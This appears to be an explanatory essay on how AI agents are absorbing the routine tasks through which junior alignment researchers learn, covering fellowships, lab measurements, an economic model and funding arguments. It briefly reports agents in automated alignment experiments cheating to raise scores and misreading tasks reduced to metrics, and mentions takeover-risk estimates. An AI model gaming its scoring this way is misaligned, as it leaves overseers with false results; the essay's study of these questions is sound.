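# The loss of starter tasks for junior alignment researchers

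## What junior alignment researchers have done, and how much of it AI now does

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, and to find out when the systems do not. Some train models to behave better, some test them for deception and other failures, and some study the computations inside them that produce a behaviour. Junior researchers have learned largely by doing the simpler parts of this work for more experienced people, such as running experiments, building datasets and checking published results. An AI agent is a program built on a language model that writes code, runs it and acts on the results without a person directing each step. Agents now do much of the work that junior researchers learned from, and people in the field disagree about what this means for the next generation of researchers.

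### How people enter the field

People enter alignment research by four main routes. A PhD gives a student several years on one line of research under a supervisor. A residency is a paid, fixed-length post inside a lab, typically for someone who already has a related skill such as software engineering or physics. Other people go straight into a first job, often as an engineer who builds and runs experiments for a research team. Others take a fellowship, a funded programme that pairs newcomers with mentors for several months.

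MATS (Machine Alignment Transparency and Security), a charity with offices in Berkeley and London, runs one of the best-known fellowships. By its own count, it has trained more than 527 researchers since late 2021, and 80% of its alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency or security. A fellow usually spends 12 weeks on research with a mentor, while a research manager helps to scope the project and clear obstacles. The autumn 2026 cohort ran for ten weeks, and the cohort that starts in January 2027 will work 40 hours a week for 12 weeks, according to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*. MATS pays a stipend of $1,250 a week, provides housing and meals, and gives each fellow $2,000 a week of computing power. Afterwards fellows can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, and MATS admits over 80% of fellows to it.

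Most fellows have a project of their own, which they scope with their mentor in the early weeks, according to *Applying to MATS*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Past cohorts had to produce a proposal or research plan and later a poster for a symposium. MATS expects fellows to become more independent as the programme goes on. But even an independent project contains a great deal of routine work, and a beginner needs someone else to specify much of it.

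### Starter tasks and what they teach

A starter task is a routine piece of research that a senior researcher gives to a newcomer. The senior researcher has already chosen the question and the method, and the newcomer does the execution, which means carrying out the step. Six starter tasks are typical.

One starter task is reproducing a paper, which means rebuilding the code behind a published result and checking that it gives the same numbers. Often it doesn't at first. While finding out why, the newcomer learns how many choices a paper leaves out and how much a result can change when only the random seed for training is different.

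Another starter task is running an evaluation suite, a fixed set of tests, on a new model. The suite might hold several hundred prompts that tempt a model to lie, plus a program that scores the answers. Newcomers learn to be suspicious of the scores. A model that scores zero on deception may be honest, or it may have refused every prompt, or the scoring program may have failed to parse its answers. After being misled once or twice, newcomers start reading the transcripts before they trust the average score.

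Training a probe or a sparse autoencoder with given settings is a task in interpretability, the study of what happens inside models. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer) to see whether they contain some piece of information, such as whether a statement is true. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite those activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. Many of these features have a meaning that a person can name. Once someone has chosen the settings, the training is mechanical. Junior researchers learn from checking the results afterward, for example when they find that a very accurate probe has detected sentence length instead of truth.

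Cleaning a dataset means removing duplicates, correcting labels and deleting examples that give the answer away. The work is dull, but it may be the best introduction to the subject matter. Someone who has decided four hundred times whether a reply counts as sycophantic (telling users what they want to hear) knows where that concept becomes unclear.

The last two tasks, watching training runs for trouble and debugging failed ones, go together. A run can take minutes or weeks, and it can fail because of a bad line of code, a full disk or a setting that makes the model's errors grow out of control. Finding the cause teaches newcomers to change one thing at a time and gives them a sense of how long things take, which they need to plan a project.

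All of these tasks produce something to show at the next meeting, where much of the teaching happens. For example, a junior might bring a plot showing the opposite effect from the one expected. The senior researcher might ask how many samples there were, request another control experiment, get excited, or drop the project. Juniors who see this often enough begin to predict the reaction.

Junior researchers are picking up tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down and which people acquire through practice and by watching others. Research taste, the ability to judge which questions and experiments are worth doing, is largely of this kind. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes it as industry parlance for an intuitive sense of which ideas might work. People usually acquire it through apprenticeship, which means learning a craft by doing useful work under an experienced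 person, with or without a formal contract.

In an apprenticeship, the junior does routine work in exchange for teaching. Dan Valentine, a former fellow now at Anthropic, recalls on the MATS site that his mentor spent a lot of time discussing the research, advised on its direction, and got the team access to more models and computing budget. When juniors do useful work for a team, nobody has to pay separately for such teaching. If an AI agent can do the same work for a few dollars, the junior has less to offer in return.

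### How much of this work agents now do

In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (March 2026), David Demitri Africa wrote that AI is rapidly automating technical execution. His examples nearly match the list above: implementing a paper's method, training a sparse autoencoder with given settings, and running an evaluation suite. Sparse autoencoders are an example of how quickly research becomes routine. In September 2023, using them to interpret language models was a research contribution, and MATS still features Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues' paper on it among its fellows' work.

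AI companies have begun to publish measurements that can be set beside Africa's judgement. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* that it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that completes clearly specified pieces of research under a person's direction, including pieces that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Apart from those longer pieces, this could describe a new fellow's job.

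A second instalment followed on November 18: OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), this time subtitled *The jagged frontier*. OpenAI sorted the tasks that its researchers had delegated to agents by how long a person would need for them, and estimated how often the agents finished without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these results:

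| Tasks that OpenAI's researchers delegated | Period | Finished unaided |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two to four hours of human work | March 2026 | 23% |
| Two to four hours of human work | October 2026 | 46% |
| Four to eight hours of human work | March 2026 | 13% |
| Four to eight hours of human work | October 2026 | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 1 August to 18 October 2026 | 79% |
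| Writing code for running and serving models | 1 August to 18 October 2026 | 25% |

These are shares of the tasks that researchers chose to delegate, so 46% does not mean that agents do 46% of the research. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegate between March and October. Some of the rise could come from people learning which tasks to give an agent. The figures also cover the whole research organisation, not just the alignment staff.

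The gap between 79% for watching training runs, a starter task, and 25% for serving code matters more for juniors than the averages do. Serving code has to deliver a model's answers quickly to many users, and few teams would give this specialist engineering to a beginner. These results suggest that agents do better on junior work than the overall rate implies, though two categories are weak evidence.

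Debugging has moved in the same direction. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with broken experiments. OpenAI reported in September that attendance had fallen during 2026, that one team had stopped holding sessions, and that fewer people were posting in one of the main internal channels for technical support. OpenAI counts this as a bottleneck removed, and for the experiments it surely is, but office hours also let less experienced people watch more experienced ones diagnose faults. At Anthropic, the company's own model, Claude, diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken pipeline and then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

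Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduces an index of how much AI research and development Claude leads. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. The Rundown AI reports that the index rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. The index weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on ratings generated by Claude, so it is not directly comparable with OpenAI's success rates.

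People still do much of the work. Over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed in the six months before September involved at least one human intervention, and high-level planning was a minimal share of researchers' agent use. In interviews for the November report, researchers criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". Outside the labs, Hong (2026) tried six models on real work tasks at the research group Epoch AI in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

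In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. The question was hypothetical, but the number of workweeks spent on contributions that OpenAI classified as safety and alignment rose 77% between January and September. OpenAI linked the increase to new hires, transfers from other teams and the aftermath of a security incident in July.

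### Agents that run alignment experiments

Evidence from alignment itself comes mainly from two Anthropic projects. The first, published in April 2026, concerned weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model teaches a stronger one, as a stand-in for humans overseeing AI smarter than themselves. A method scores 0 if the strong model ends up no better than its teacher and 1 if the strong model performs as well as it possibly could. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four promising methods from earlier work and reached 0.23. Their work was close in form to a starter task, since they adjusted known methods on a fixed dataset and reported the best score.

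The team then gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a workspace each, a shared forum and a server that returned scores. Each copy got a different, deliberately vague starting point. The agents reached 0.97 over five days and 800 cumulative hours, at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. MATS allots a single fellow more than that in computing power over 12 weeks.

The study cannot show how much of the agents' advantage came from skill and how much from the number of experiments they ran, since the two researchers had a week and the agents had 800 hours. *Takes on automating alignment*, an April 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that people might have beaten the agents if they had run as many experiments. Anthropic suggests that running many experiments may make up for a lack of research taste.

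The result also generalized unevenly. The agents' best method scored 0.94 on mathematics problems they had not worked on and 0.47 on coding, and it gave no statistically significant improvement when the team tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with production training systems. Some agents also cheated. On the mathematics task, one skipped the weak teacher and had the strong model choose whichever answer was most common. According to Anthropic's longer write-up, the team had already put substantial effort into removing shortcuts from its datasets, for instance by balancing true and false labels at every level of difficulty for coding questions. People caught the cheating and disqualified the entries.

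The second project covers more of a junior researcher's work. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner set agents to fix ten known faults in small models, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training). Four agents surveyed the literature. Five more then worked for up to 48 hours, repeatedly proposing a method, writing it up as a short paper, training a model for about 30 minutes and submitting it for scoring. Reading papers, implementing methods, training models and responding to test results make up most of a fellow's work in the first weeks.

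For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in technical AI safety had up to eight hours each to devise a method. They covered seven of the ten faults, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favors the agents, because the researchers could not revise an idea after seeing its score and the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues give the first reason for not treating it as a direct comparison. Stronger evidence comes from another test, in which Chen and colleagues started 30 agent runs from a researcher's idea and 30 from the agents' own, and the two groups did about equally well. An agent cost roughly $4 an hour, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour.

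Both projects used problems that a computer can score. The LessWrong post recommends putting more alignment questions in that form. It suggests, for example, that an agent filtering training data could maximise the reduction in misbehaviour per example removed. Much alignment work is hard to score this way. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, describes "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which lack clear criteria for success and on which people make systematic errors of judgement. One such task is measuring alignment. Researchers can't safely put an advanced AI where it could do serious harm to see what happens, so they have to study proxies such as honesty and decide whether those proxies are any good. Another fuzzy task is choosing which research directions deserve resources. Both need the kind of judgement that people used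 to develop through starter tasks.

Both Anthropic projects came out of the Anthropic Fellows Program, so some early-career researchers are already building and supervising the agents that do this work.

There are three main views of what this will lead to. The first is that the field is losing the work that trains its researchers, and will run short of senior people some years after it stops needing junior ones. The second, Africa's, is that the real bottleneck is formalising vague concerns and choosing directions, so funders should pay for judgement instead of execution. The third is that juniors will start on harder work, with agents doing the tasks that juniors once did for others.

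## The case that the field is losing the work that trains its researchers

Suppose a senior alignment researcher needs to run an existing evaluation suite on a new model. An agent can do it by the afternoon for a few dollars. A new fellow would need a week and several conversations, and might have to start again halfway, but by the end she would have learned something about how evaluation results can be misleading. The researcher has a deadline, so they give the job to the agent.

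He has chosen sensibly. Teaching her would have taken him hours, and most of the benefit would have gone to the fellow herself, the lab that hires her next, and the juniors she might later supervise. Every senior researcher faces the same tradeoff, so each can choose sensibly while the field trains too few people. Economists call this an externality, an effect on people who had no part in the decision.

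Before AI agents, a mentor who needed an evaluation done had to ask somebody to do it, and the work trained that person, so nobody had to plan for the future supply of researchers. People who hold this view believe that agents now let the research get done without training anyone. They expect the damage to stay hidden for years, because today's senior researchers keep the judgement they already have and get more done than before.

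Software engineers have already described something like this. Yu and Moon (2026), in *Who Will Become the Next Senior?*, interviewed six senior engineers and eight juniors in South Korea. One start-up founder let many of his junior engineers go in the second half of 2025 and noticed no effect on productivity. He could think of nothing that a junior did better than a 100,000-won Claude subscription. Yet even as his company added to the problem, he said that who will become the next senior is a serious question that nobody can answer. He felt that his own generation was safe because their long experience lets them judge whether an AI's output is right.

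One of the six seniors, however, said that juniors' work at his large company, and what they learn from it, had hardly changed, except that they now had AI as well. Yu and Moon suggest, tentatively, that formal onboarding and training protect juniors at such firms, while start-ups give the work to whoever does it most cheaply. If so, an alignment organisation with a dozen staff is more likely to lose its starter tasks than a safety team inside a big company. The evidence is thin, though. The participants came from the researchers' own contacts, and the account of what happens at work rests on the six seniors, because the juniors were students or recent graduates who had not yet started their careers.

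### What the MATS interviews found

The best evidence about alignment itself comes from 23 interviews that John Teichman conducted for MATS Research in the last quarter of 2025. He spoke to hiring managers, research leads and funders at AI companies, non-profits, think tanks and government bodies, mostly about technical work but also about policy.

Their main complaint was a lack of people who can supervise. Plenty of talented juniors want to enter the field, but even where there is money to hire them, a senior researcher can mentor only so many before the quality of the mentoring drops. Organisations therefore pick people who need little supervision, typically experienced researchers who can set their own agenda and contribute at once. They also rely heavily on references from colleagues they trust, because a bad hire uses up supervision they can't spare. A few larger organisations had room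 for more people, but internal headcount rules stopped them from hiring.

The interviewees also said senior engineers get far more out of AI agents than junior ones. An experienced engineer notices when an agent's code is poorly designed and tells the agent what to change. Juniors often accept the code unchanged, and someone has to rewrite it later. Teichman calls this the automation paradox: AI may raise the standard newcomers have to meet, because the valuable skill is now judging the output. The organisations expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors for execution and more people with research taste who can direct AI systems.

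Together, these findings show that junior researchers have fewer ways to acquire the judgement that employers want from the first day. Agents do more and more of the work through which people used to acquire it, and the senior researchers who could teach it have no time. The interviewees attribute the shortage of supervision to the field's rapid growth, and it would exist without agents, but Teichman claims that automation makes it worse.

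MATS sorts researchers into three types. Iterators run experiments quickly on an existing agenda, Connectors create new agendas, and Amplifiers support other people's research, for instance by managing projects that span several organisations. Most starter tasks are small versions of Iterator work, so if agents were already making juniors redundant, we would expect demand for Iterators to fall first. But in late 2025 technical organisations still strongly preferred them.

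That preference also appears in MATS's earlier report, from May 2024. It ranked Iterators above Amplifiers for the safety teams of the big labs, above machine learning engineers for technical organisations with fewer than ten staff, and above Connectors for independent research. Only organisations of 10 to 30 people put Amplifiers first.

Most of the technical organisations interviewed expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over the daily work of iterating. A reader of the 2025 study asked in the comments how well the 2024 report had held up. Teichman replied that MATS had not formally checked, but his impression was that the three types still made sense while the emphasis was moving. Labs still want Iterators, he wrote, but admit that AI will largely replace those skills within a few years. They now want a cross between a Connector and an Iterator, or at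 least Iterators with extreme research taste. Connectors used to be in less demand because most organisations have one founder with an agenda and everyone else iterates on it. Nathan Labenz described the same shift around the start of 2026, in his introduction to The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an interview with MATS's co-executive director Ryan Kidd. He attributed it partly to the growth of organisations and partly to coding agents, which make the engineering easier.

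An employer that asks for an Iterator with extreme research taste is asking for someone another organisation has already trained. This is the same externality, because the employer benefits from training it did not provide.

The study doesn't support much more than that. Teichman describes it as a synthesis of impressions from interviews, and it contains no counts, only phrases like "a majority". He interviewed people who hire but none of the juniors they turned down. The remarks about bad code concern engineering at AI companies more than research experiments. MATS trains researchers and asked for donations in the same post, so it has an interest in finding that training is scarce, although that doesn't make the finding wrong. The forecasts of two to five years are guesses, and they predate the Anthropic projects in which agents ran alignment experiments by themselves, so they may be too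 slow.

The whole case depends on the assumption that people become good at choosing research by first doing the routine parts of it. The interviews did not address this either.

### Ide's model of the loss

In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, the economist Ide (2026) assumes that starter tasks train junior workers and works out what follows. His model covers a whole economy, and his examples are mostly bankers, lawyers and consultants.

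Everyone in the model lives for two periods, first as a novice and then as an expert. Novices start out identical and without money. Experts differ in skill, and their skill is tacit, so a novice can learn it only by working beside an expert.

Each expert runs one project, which consists of a quantity N of routine tasks. Machines can do a quantity I of these, and they do them better than novices. Novices do the remaining N − I. Each novice does one unit, so each expert hires N − I novices, which Ide assumes is greater than one.

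A novice who has worked beside an expert becomes exactly as skilled as that expert in the next period. Suppose N − I is three. The best expert of one generation then leaves three equally good ones in the next. There are as many novices as experts, so the most skilled third of the experts take all the novices, the others get none, and their weaker skills die out with them. Average skill rises with each generation, and in the long run output grows at a rate that depends on two things:

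1 + g = (N − I)^θ

Here g is the growth of output per period and N − I is the number of novices per expert, as before. The symbol θ (theta), between 0 and 1, measures how common exceptionally skilled people are. If θ is close to 0, they are so rare that copying the best experts adds very little, and growth falls toward zero.

Now let machines learn to do a further quantity Δ (delta) of the novices' tasks. Output jumps at once, for two reasons. Machines do these tasks better than novices did, and the novices whom the top experts no longer need go to less skilled experts, who can now run projects of their own. But each top expert now trains only N − I − Δ people. Write s for Δ divided by N − I, which is the share of the novices' work that machines have taken over. The growth factor 1 + g then shrinks by a factor of (1 − s)^θ. If a period lasts T years, the loss per year comes to

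lost annual growth ≈ −(θ / T) × ln(1 − s)

where ln is the natural logarithm.

In the September 2025 version of the paper, Ide estimated that automating 5% of entry-level tasks would lower annual US growth by about 0.05 percentage points, and automating 30% would lower it by about 0.35. Both figures fit the formula if θ / T is about 0.0098. For 5%, ln(0.95) is −0.051, and multiplying by 0.0098 gives a loss of 0.05 percentage points. For 30%, ln(0.7) is −0.357, which gives a loss of 0.35 points. Automating six times as many tasks reduces growth by seven times as much, because each novice removed is a larger share of those who are left. Over 30 years, a loss of 0.35 points a year leaves output about 10% lower than it would have been.

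These numbers are small and depend heavily on θ / T. The 2026 version has an illustrative chart with more dramatic settings: 1.7 novices per expert, machines twice as productive as novices, a θ of 0.5, and 29% of the novices' work automated. Output then jumps by 68% when the machines arrive. By the third period it is slightly below where it would have been without them, and it keeps falling further behind. If a period lasts ten years, as the chart's discount factor suggests, growth drops from about 2.7% to 0.9% a year. That is five times the loss in the US estimate for nearly the same share of tasks. The direction of the effect follows from the model, but its size depends mostly on which settings one believes.

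All novices keep their jobs in this account. The harm comes entirely from some of them working beside weaker experts instead of the best ones, and later passing on weaker skills themselves. Ide's evidence that this matters comes from outside AI. One example is Paul Oyer's 2006 finding that economists who finish their PhDs in a year with few academic openings start at lower-ranked institutions and produce less research for years afterwards. Ide admits that payroll studies of young workers in AI-exposed occupations can't settle the point, because they do not yet show where displaced juniors end up.

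An expert may automate a novice's job even when the lost training is worth more than the gain, because novices can't pay enough to prevent it, as they would in a perfect market. A place beside a great expert is worth a lot to a novice over a lifetime, but novices have no money, and no bank will lend against tacit knowledge, which it can neither inspect nor seize. Novices can only offer to work for a low wage, and the wage can't fall below zero. At a wage of zero, the best experts have more willing novices than places, and they receive nothing for the extra value of the training they provide. So they compare only the novice's output with the machine's, and choose the machine. Ide proves that automation can therefore leave people worse off overall, counting the income of present and future generations, provided that they give enough weight to the future.

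The effect on the economy depends on how many novices each expert still needs. If the number stays above one, every novice still finds a place and growth continues, but more slowly. If it falls to exactly one, each expert trains a single replacement, so every novice still has a mentor but growth stops in the long run. Below one, growth also stops and some novices find no expert to learn from.

### How well the model fits alignment

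Alignment fits the model. Juniors mostly offer their mentors work, good mentors are scarce, and more people want to train under them than there are places. But donors already pay for part of the training in alignment by funding MATS's fellowships. Ide lists subsidies for junior posts with good mentors, and public support for residencies, among the possible remedies, so the field has had a version of the remedy for years. Donors can't easily buy mentors' attention, which by Teichman's account runs short even when there is funding.

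The more serious problem is that Ide assumes every routine task teaches equally well. He drops this assumption in an appendix, where a quantity ζ of the novices' tasks teaches nothing. Growth then depends on N − I − ζ, the number of novices per expert who learn. Suppose a project has work for five fellows, two of whom only watch training runs and relabel data. If machines take over those two jobs, three fellows still learn from the mentor, so output rises and long-run growth doesn't slow. Growth slows only when machines take a third job.

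So it matters which starter tasks taught little. Watching training runs probably taught the least, since nothing happened for most of those hours. Training a probe taught little until the results came in, and cleaning a dataset taught little after the first few hundred examples. Newcomers also didn't learn much from running a familiar evaluation suite for the tenth time. Reproducing a paper and debugging are different, since newcomers learn from the difficulty itself.

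On this reading, much of the work that agents have taken over was no great loss. That includes monitoring training runs, which once took up juniors' hours and which OpenAI's agents already do well.

But Ide also assumes that machines take over the least instructive tasks first. In alignment, the order seems to depend instead on how easily a computer can check the result. Rebuilding a paper's method is easy to check, because the results can be compared with the published numbers, and it is among the most instructive things a beginner can do. It is also on David Africa's list of work that AI is rapidly automating. Debugging is being automated too, judging by the falling attendance at OpenAI's office hours. If instructive tasks are automated early, the harmless stage of automation is short or never happens.

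The appendix also has a gap. Ide works out growth there but not wages, where dull tasks matter most. A junior who relabelled data all week learned little from most of it, but the work was useful and earned her an hour with the mentor on Friday. The model treats teaching and non-teaching tasks as separate jobs for separate people. In alignment the same fellow did both, and the dull tasks helped to earn her the rest. She may lose the mentor's time if those tasks are taken away, even if they taught her nothing.

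Two other extensions are more favorable to automation. In one, only some novices learn the expert's skill, and the share who do may fall as the group grows. Teichman's interviewees described this when they said that mentoring gets worse with too many juniors. If half of a mentor's six fellows learn the skill, the mentor trains three researchers. If the mentor has four fellows and each has a four-in-five chance of learning it, the expected number is 3.2, so the smaller group does slightly better.

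The other extension lets experts run several projects at once. If machines save an expert enough time, the expert can take on more projects and train more novices in total, even though each project needs fewer. An alignment mentor with good agents might supervise eight small projects instead of three. In Ide's formulas this works only if machines are much better than novices and the expert's time on a project isn't set mainly by the slowest part of supervision. In alignment that slowest part may well be overseeing the juniors, so handing the other tasks to agents would free little of the mentor's time. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits displacement better than this kind of expansion. In a related model by Luis Garicano and Luis Rayo, which follows a single expert and novice, AI can make training more worthwhile.

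The last difficulty is the timescale. In Ide's model the gain comes now and the loss a generation later, so the result depends on how much weight the future gets, and many alignment researchers doubt that the field has a generation left. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that 2033 seemed to him a decent central estimate for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across the board, with a 20% chance by 2028. He also described the field's main strategy as building AI systems that speed up alignment research. Someone who accepts both statements could reasonably give the evaluation suite to the agent without worrying about the supply of researchers in 2045.

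But a novice in alignment can become an expert in less than a generation. MATS began in late 2021, and by the start of 2026 its alumni included Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research and Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus, two AI safety research organisations. If a fellow takes about four years to become a senior researcher, then by around 2030 the field will lack the senior people it didn't train in 2026. That is before Kidd's central date, and in the years when he expects careful human judgement about AI to matter most.

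## The case for funding judgement and leaving execution to AI

Most of the people who will direct alignment research before 2030 have already finished their training. Some in the field therefore argue that it should let starter tasks disappear, because by the time today's newcomers have good judgement, AI will be doing the work or the chance to do it will have passed. Until then, they think, money should go to researchers who already have good judgement and to the AI agents that carry out their ideas.

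David Demitri Africa made the clearest case for spending on judgement in his March 2026 note. He seems to have written it for colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), since he cites evidence "from AISI internally". He is now a research scientist at Resolution, a new alignment nonprofit, according to his MATS fellowship page. He doesn't discuss in the note how future researchers will learn, so he neither defends nor weighs the loss of training that results from his advice.

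### Four kinds of research

Africa thinks five properties of a task determine how fast AI takes it over: how easily someone can check the output, how well the task is specified, how quickly feedback arrives, how much training data exists for that kind of work, and how many fields it draws on. By all five measures, AI should be quick to take over running an existing evaluation suite on a new model. The instructions exist, the scores arrive within hours, and anyone can compare them with earlier scores. Models have been trained on a lot of similar code, and the job needs little beyond engineering. He calls this kind of work "specified technical execution".

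Open-ended technical work within one field is harder to hand over to AI. For example, a researcher designing a new evaluation for steganography (hiding a message in ordinary-looking text) has a clear goal, but has to decide how to provoke the behaviour and what would count as catching it.

Formalisation means turning a vague worry into a question precise enough to answer. One of Africa's examples is deceptive alignment, roughly the worry that a model behaves well in training only because this serves some other goal. Somebody has to define it precisely enough to write a test and trust that the test measures the right thing. Researchers disagree about which models, if any, are real cases, so they can't check a definition against agreed examples. Africa thinks conceptual and strategic judgement is even further beyond AI. This includes setting research agendas and weighing several kinds of evidence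 to decide how far to trust a model.

He expected AI to take over nearly all alignment-relevant execution within 6 to 12 months. In formalisation, he expected it to help with brainstorming and perhaps double a researcher's speed, but to make no leap for 18 months. He thought formalisation was holding alignment back, because three of the five agendas he had in mind had yet to find the right precise questions.

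If that is correct, people who can pick the right question become more valuable as execution gets easier, because each good question gets answered sooner. Africa therefore advised the field to stop funding implementation capacity. He said grantmakers should pay for open-ended technical work and formalisation, while his own team should concentrate on formalisation and strategy and build tools to offload execution. He would still hire people who build such tools or are unusually good at directing AI. He had low confidence in his advice on hiring many people with research taste, but his views could affect funding because the institute runs the Alignment Project, which UK AISI describes as a global fund of over £27 million.

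The advice treats taste as something funders find in people and then pay for, but those people had to acquire it somewhere. Resolution, where Africa now works, attributes it to "long experience and intensive mentorship", and for most alignment researchers that experience included a great deal of execution. Nobody has shown that the execution is what developed their taste. Choosing a project and watching it fail might teach as much as debugging someone else's.

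Africa raises the possibility that taste is nothing more than reasoning and search, so that a machine can find what feels to a person like an intuitive leap by trying many routes. In that case models will soon have taste, and money spent on human judgement will buy little. If taste instead grows slowly out of practice, new researchers won't develop it without that practice. His advice works best between these two cases, if AI lacks taste for at least a year and a half and the people who already have it are enough for that long.

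### How the forecast has held up

Africa's 12 months end in March 2027. By December 2026, AI has automated much, but not nearly all, of the execution in alignment research.

His forecast seems most accurate where a computer can score the result. Anthropic's agents beat two researchers who were tuning known methods, and the agents in the study by Chen and colleagues beat the researchers' proposals for fixing known faults. But these agents also chose their own methods, some from deliberately vague starting points, which is the kind of open-ended technical work Africa wanted grantmakers to keep funding. Easy checking seems to have mattered more than a precise specification, so a grant for open-ended work with a good metric may go out of date almost as fast as a grant for execution.

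AI also progressed faster in mathematics than he expected. He guessed that automation of well-scoped theory would lag behind experimental machine learning by 6 to 12 months, and that human theorists would stay essential for longer. In May, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a problem about points in a plane that had been open since 1946. Resolution cites this as a sign that automated alignment research may now be possible, but adds that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. If so, theorists would still do the formalising, while AI would do much of the proving.

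Work inside a real organisation has been slower to automate. Africa relied partly on METR, a research organisation that estimates how long a task can be, in human working hours, for a model to complete it about half the time. He started from METR's figure of 14.5 hours, which he suspected was too high, and assumed that it doubled every 129 days. That gives about 50 hours by the end of October, counting a day as 24 hours, as he does. But that month, OpenAI's agents completed without help slightly under half of the delegated tasks that take a person two to four hours.

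METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas a researcher's request often depends on things that only colleagues know. Africa reported that Anthropic blamed its own remaining difficulties on missing context and tools. Still, a more than tenfold gap between the two measures suggests that the forecast relied too heavily on the benchmark. If the odds of success on OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks keep growing as they did between March and October, AI will complete about 64% of them unaided by March 2027. AI probably succeeds more often on fully specified tasks than on that mixture, so the forecast may be only a few months early.

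Someone also has to check what the agents produce. Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation, found this hard in three automated alignment runs in 2026. Each run produced a couple of hundred proposed code changes in dense jargon, and researchers who read the logs often came away with wrong impressions. The models sometimes cheated to raise a score, and it was hard to predict when. They often misunderstood the spirit of a task that researchers had reduced to a metric. Execution took little effort, but finding out what had happened took skilled people's time.

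Execution isn't always cheap, either. In mid-August the median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 of agent time a day at list prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. By November some were using up to $23,000 a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). At $600 a day, a five-day week costs $3,000, close to the $3,250 that MATS spends each week on a fellow's stipend and computing power. For a team using agents at this rate, Africa's advice moves money from people to computing without saving much.

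The part of Africa's forecast that matters most for his advice is the hardest to check. He called the quantitative evidence on formalisation "thin" and asked readers whether good benchmarks existed. OpenAI's researchers still complained in November about their agents' judgement, which fits his view, but their complaints don't measure it. Funders who follow his advice are betting on a skill that nobody has yet found a good way to measure.

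### Hiring people who already have judgement

Resolution is putting something close to Africa's advice into practice. Researchers from UK AISI's Alignment Team and Timaeus founded it in 2026 under the name Sequent. They want 40 to 80 staff within two years, working on both theory and experiment with heavy use of agents. They expected to raise $100 to $150 million at first, and Resolution has since announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder.

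The founders plan to hire experienced researchers and do not currently plan to recruit or develop people who still need substantial mentorship. They concede that this may reduce opportunities for that group, call the effect unwelcome, and ask for ideas, such as postdoc-like positions for younger researchers with their own agendas. But Gillen writes in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that the team, which works on the theory of how minds pursue goals, will recruit more experienced researchers soon and interns and juniors later.

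Jesse Hoogland, one of Resolution's founders, came through MATS. If most of the field hired only people trained by others, there would be fewer trained people to hire. Resolution's founders write that a lack of experienced researchers is already limiting how much money funders can spend, and that they may make the shortage worse by recruiting the same people.

They give reasons for concentrating senior researchers anyway. If separate groups share ideas every six months and superintelligence arrives in a few years, the ideas go through only a few rounds of improvement. People in the same building can go through many more. Senior researchers may therefore achieve more together in that time, even if the field trains nobody.

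The stock is also not quite fixed, because the field can recruit from other disciplines. Daniel Murfet, another founder, left a tenured post in mathematics, and Africa expects mathematicians, theorists and senior cognitive scientists to become much more productive with AI. This works as long as other disciplines keep training people, but they have AI agents too, which could disrupt that training. Recruiting from outside also suits theory better than the study of model behaviour, where a newcomer from mathematics may be no better than a first-year fellow at judging whether an evaluation result is real.

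### The argument from time

Suppose a fellow starts at MATS in January 2027. After twelve weeks and a full-year extension, she would finish in spring 2028. After two more years of supervised work, she might be ready to mentor others, around 2030. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028, and expects that such a system could do alignment research too.

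She may not have that long. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training AI on human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells, *Driverless*, 2026). He meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would make the decisions and people couldn't stop them. He put the chance at 10% within one year and near 50% within three if AI labs take no proactive steps (EconoTimes, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%*, 2026). In an interview summarised in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he said no current approach had a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence. On this account, the hope is that AI systems will work out the solution themselves while progress is at its fastest.

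An automated researcher wouldn't immediately make a junior researcher useless. In a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes the arrival of AI that matches the best human alignment researchers from "hand-off", the point at which people no longer play a meaningful role in keeping the research safe or good. Between the two, people might still check the work. He expects checking to be hardest in conceptual research, where people evaluate work mainly by thinking about it. So her training would keep its value until hand-off or an AI takeover, which could come well after March 2028.

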